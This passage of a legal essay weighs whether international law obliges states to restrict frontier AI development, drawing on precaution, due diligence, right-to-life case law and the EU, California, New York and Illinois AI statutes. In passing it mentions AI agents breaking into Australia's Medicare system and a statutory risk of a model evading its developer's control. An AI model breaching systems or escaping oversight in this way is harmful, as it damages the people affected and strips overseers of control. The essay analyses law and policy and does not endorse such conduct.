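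That sentence describes only a trend towards customary law. Thirteen years later, ITLOS (2024) quoted it in its opinion on climate change without saying whether precaution had become customary law. Both opinions also interpret the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never joined.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change, and the Court's July 2025 answer appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The Court recognised two customary duties as directly relevant: to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. It classed precaution separately, among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply the rules. Within the climate treaties, it said, these principles "do not constitute standalone obligations". The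 opinion doesn't bind states, although the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls it authoritative guidance.

The first step of the argument therefore goes beyond what the courts have accepted. A weaker claim may be enough, because precaution can also affect what a state must do under an existing duty.

### From pollution to AI

The Court was writing about the environment, and the best-known sentence of Principle 15 covers only measures against "environmental degradation", as ITLOS pointed out in 2011. Neither necessarily covers AI, which could in theory kill everyone without polluting anything.

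Druzin and colleagues reply with examples from public health. The WTO's agreement on food safety, for instance, lets governments take provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. But states negotiated these rules hazard by hazard, and they would have had little need to if a general rule already covered every danger to life. In a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law.

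The best authority for a broader principle is *Artegodan*, a 2002 judgment of what is now the EU's General Court. The court held that precaution protects health, consumer safety and the environment across all the Community's activities, and that it requires authorities to act against potential risks. This is much closer to what Druzin and colleagues need, but it is EU law and doesn't bind the United States or China. Despite this broad reading of precaution, the court ruled for the makers of slimming drugs who had challenged the European Commission's order to take their products off the market. It found that the Commission had no power to make the order and that, in any case, no new scientific evidence about the drugs justified it.

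An older rule may be a better foundation for a duty about AI. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Ruling on the incident in 1949, the World Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The 2025 opinion cites this as one origin of the duty to prevent environmental harm, but the rule as the Court first stated it isn't limited to pollution and doesn't rely on precaution.

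Australia might invoke it over the Medicare breach, arguing that the United States now knows that agents run by an American company have broken into a foreign government's system, and must take reasonable steps to prevent a repetition. The argument is untested, but it rests on an event that nobody disputes. It is harder to extend to the risk of extinction, because a government can say that it doesn't know of any such danger and that the experts don't either.

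### How much care is enough?

Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so a state that has taken proper care isn't responsible merely because harm occurs. ITLOS explained in 2024 that a state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant in using them. The duty is particularly relevant where private companies carry out the activity, as with AI.

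The World Court agreed with the tribunal that a state falls short of its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". It also said that states should not delay prevention because of scientific uncertainty. This is the most useful part of the opinion for Druzin and colleagues. If the duty covers AI at all, the warnings of leading researchers and the July attack on Hugging Face would probably trigger it. A government that had never examined the danger would then be in breach.

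The care a state must take depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Extinction could hardly be more severe, but there is weaker evidence of its likelihood than the Court had for climate change. When the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", it relied on the IPCC's reports and described the risk as "indisputably established". It also said that states must take more care where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. Nobody has such evidence for extinction from AI. The Court did not say how to weigh an extreme harm of unknown probability, so a government could argue that compulsory testing is enough, and its critics could argue that anything less than a pause is negligent.

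The procedural duties are more definite. A state must assess the risks of activities that may cause significant environmental harm abroad, and sometimes notify and consult the states that might suffer. It must also cooperate. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court says that states don't have to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. If the same duties applied to AI, the United States would have to assess what its companies' most advanced systems might do to other countries, warn those countries, and negotiate seriously, but it would not have to agree to a pause.

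Precaution would not automatically require a company to prove its system safe, either. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to show that a mill on their shared river would do no significant harm. The World Court said that precaution might help to interpret the two countries' river treaty, but that this did not mean it reversed the burden of proof.

Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. They still think it makes sense for AI, because the developer holds most of the information. Judge Weeramantry reasoned the same way in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests.

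The refusal in *Pulp Mills* concerned only which state has to prove its case in an international court. Any government may still make a developer demonstrate safety before it grants a licence, as governments do with medicines. But a country that accused the United States of neglecting the danger would have to prove the neglect, even though American companies hold most of the evidence.

### Does cost limit the duty?

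Druzin and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2000 communication on precaution to distinguish cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. The communication says that whether a measure is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". They also cite *Artegodan*, which put the protection of health ahead of economic interests.

These sources support them up to a point. A government couldn't defend inaction simply by calculating that the costs of regulation slightly outweigh its benefits. But the same communication tells officials to examine the advantages and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. When the World Court discussed technology for preventing harm, it also said that the price might be a crucial factor in what others can reasonably expect of a state.

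So costs still count, including non-financial ones, but no single calculation decides the matter. A state could not easily cite expense as a reason for refusing to require any safety tests. It would have a much better case for refusing to give up all frontier development for decades, since the duty is only to do what is reasonable.

### The right to life

Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, but they require states to protect people from companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says in its General Comment 36 (2019) that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Applied to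 AI, this requirement would resemble the approval systems that some advocates of restriction want.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a narrower line of cases. When police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether the police knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues' argument that this test is unsuitable for uncertain threats to a whole society is persuasive, because regulation would come too late if states waited until the risk of extinction was immediate.

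The cases that Druzin and colleagues cite for the broader approach support it less than they suggest. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues use the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee found that Australia had violated other rights, not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court did find a violation of the right to life, but a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had already killed 39 people, and experts had warned the authorities of that danger. Neither case resembles a disputed threat from systems that nobody has built.

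General Comment 36 is the Committee's non-binding interpretation of the covenant. It endorses precaution specifically in its passage on the environment, and elsewhere it lists malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS among the threats that states should address. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect life. A government that delayed a malaria vaccine by prohibiting frontier AI would therefore have to justify the delay under the right to life.

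Druzin and colleagues respond that no scientific or military aim could make human extinction proportionate. That is true of extinction itself, but governments have to judge policies that carry some chance of it, and international law tolerates some of these policies. In 1996 the World Court could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

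Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because tribunals already exist to hear complaints, but those tribunals have little power over the main developers. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the European or the Inter-American human rights convention. China has signed the International Covenant but never ratified it, and the United States has ratified it without letting individuals complain to the Committee. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries, but that doesn't give anyone a court in which to sue them. A claimant could still bring a case against Britain, and a victory could affect one important company, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there.

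### Do poorer states owe less?

The World Court treated common but differentiated responsibilities much as it treated precaution. The principle creates no new obligations, but it affects how much care each state owes. The Court considered each state's past and present contributions to the problem and what it can do now. It refused to rely only on the division between developed and developing countries, and said that a state owes more as its economy and capacity grow. Limited means can't justify undue delay or a general exemption.

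If courts took this approach to AI, China could not escape a duty of care by calling itself a developing country, and a poor state with no AI industry would owe very little. The Court gave less support to making the biggest contributor to a harm pay. It found that the "polluter pays" principle was not part of the law it had to apply, because the climate treaties leave it out and states have not accepted it as a general rule between themselves. A demand that the United States fund most of an international AI agency because it owns most of the computing power would therefore have to succeed in negotiations.

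In 2011, ITLOS considered whether developing countries should have lighter duties when they sponsor seabed mining. It concluded that the general responsibilities apply equally to all sponsoring states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get weaker rules, and the tribunal feared a spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". AI companies would have the same incentive. The tribunal did accept that the specific duty to take precautions could be stricter for developed states, since Principle 15 refers to capabilities. It said that this duty depends in practice on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. By that measure, the United States would have a stricter duty than almost any other state.

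### Permission to restrict

The case law supports reading precaution as a permission to act much better than it supports reading it as a duty. Druzin and colleagues present permission as the weaker reading. It only protects a state that chooses to act, whereas a duty would make it unlawful for a state to do nothing.

Most restrictions would not need a legal permission based on precaution, because states are generally free to regulate business on their own territory. The United States could cap the computing power that its companies use for research whether or not precaution is customary international law. Permission becomes important when a restriction affects foreign companies, for example by keeping their models or chips out of the market, and their governments complain under a trade or investment treaty.

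In such disputes, a government doesn't have to wait for scientists to agree. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2001, in a case about an asbestos ban, that a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton would surely count as such sources. The EU's Court of Justice likewise allows restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises, provided the measures are objective and don't discriminate.

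*Biotech Products* shows the limits of this protection. According to UNCTAD, the panel found every type of European measure in the case inconsistent with WTO rules in at least some respect. One fault was procedural. Europe had in effect stopped approving new crops, and the panel held that this unduly delayed Europe's own approval procedures. The WTO's food safety agreement, which doesn't cover AI, similarly requires governments that take provisional measures to seek better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time.

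A state that blocked foreign models indefinitely while it decided what to do would therefore take a legal risk. It would be safer to publish the tests a model must pass, apply them to its own companies too, and set dates for reviewing them. Pacing with regular reviews fits these conditions more easily than a permanent ban.

### What legislatures have accepted

Statutes show which duties governments are willing to impose. They can also be evidence of customary international law if states pass them out of a sense of legal obligation. The table compares the main laws on frontier AI. The listed duties apply to developers of the most advanced models and, in the three American laws, mostly to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

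| Law | Main duties | Does it restrict development? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Mildly, through safety conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No, it requires disclosure and reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No, it requires disclosure and reporting |
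| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No, it adds an audit |

The EU AI Act comes closest to the duty that Druzin and colleagues describe. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to reduce such risks, including those that arise during development. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers concern the European market, so they would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model and using it only in its own laboratories in California.

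Druzin and colleagues object that the Act doesn't directly confront extinction. That remains true of its binding articles. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 does list loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, but signing is voluntary.

California's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But each large developer decides how much of that risk is acceptable, and must publish its approach and follow it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any training after the original run.

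California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature first approved a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. According to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law still requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

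Illinois went further on verification with the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can usefully tell the public that a company isn't following its own safety framework, but an audit requirement doesn't itself limit what the company may build.

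These laws are reasonable evidence that some governments accept a duty to find out about the danger and make companies report it, which matches the procedural side of due diligence. They are poor evidence of a duty to limit development, since legislators in both California and New York considered firmer limits that did not become law. They are also weak evidence of any rule of customary international law, because legislators in those two states argued mainly about safety and innovation, not about what international law required of them. The laws also come from three states, while the federal government has chosen a voluntary process. The UN's International Law Commission advises that when a country's own practice varies, that practice may deserve less weight.

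The American laws also don't require anyone to notify other countries of incidents, which is the duty that would help those countries most. California's incident reports go to the state's own Office of Emergency Services. These laws would not have given Australia a right to hear about the Medicare breach any sooner.
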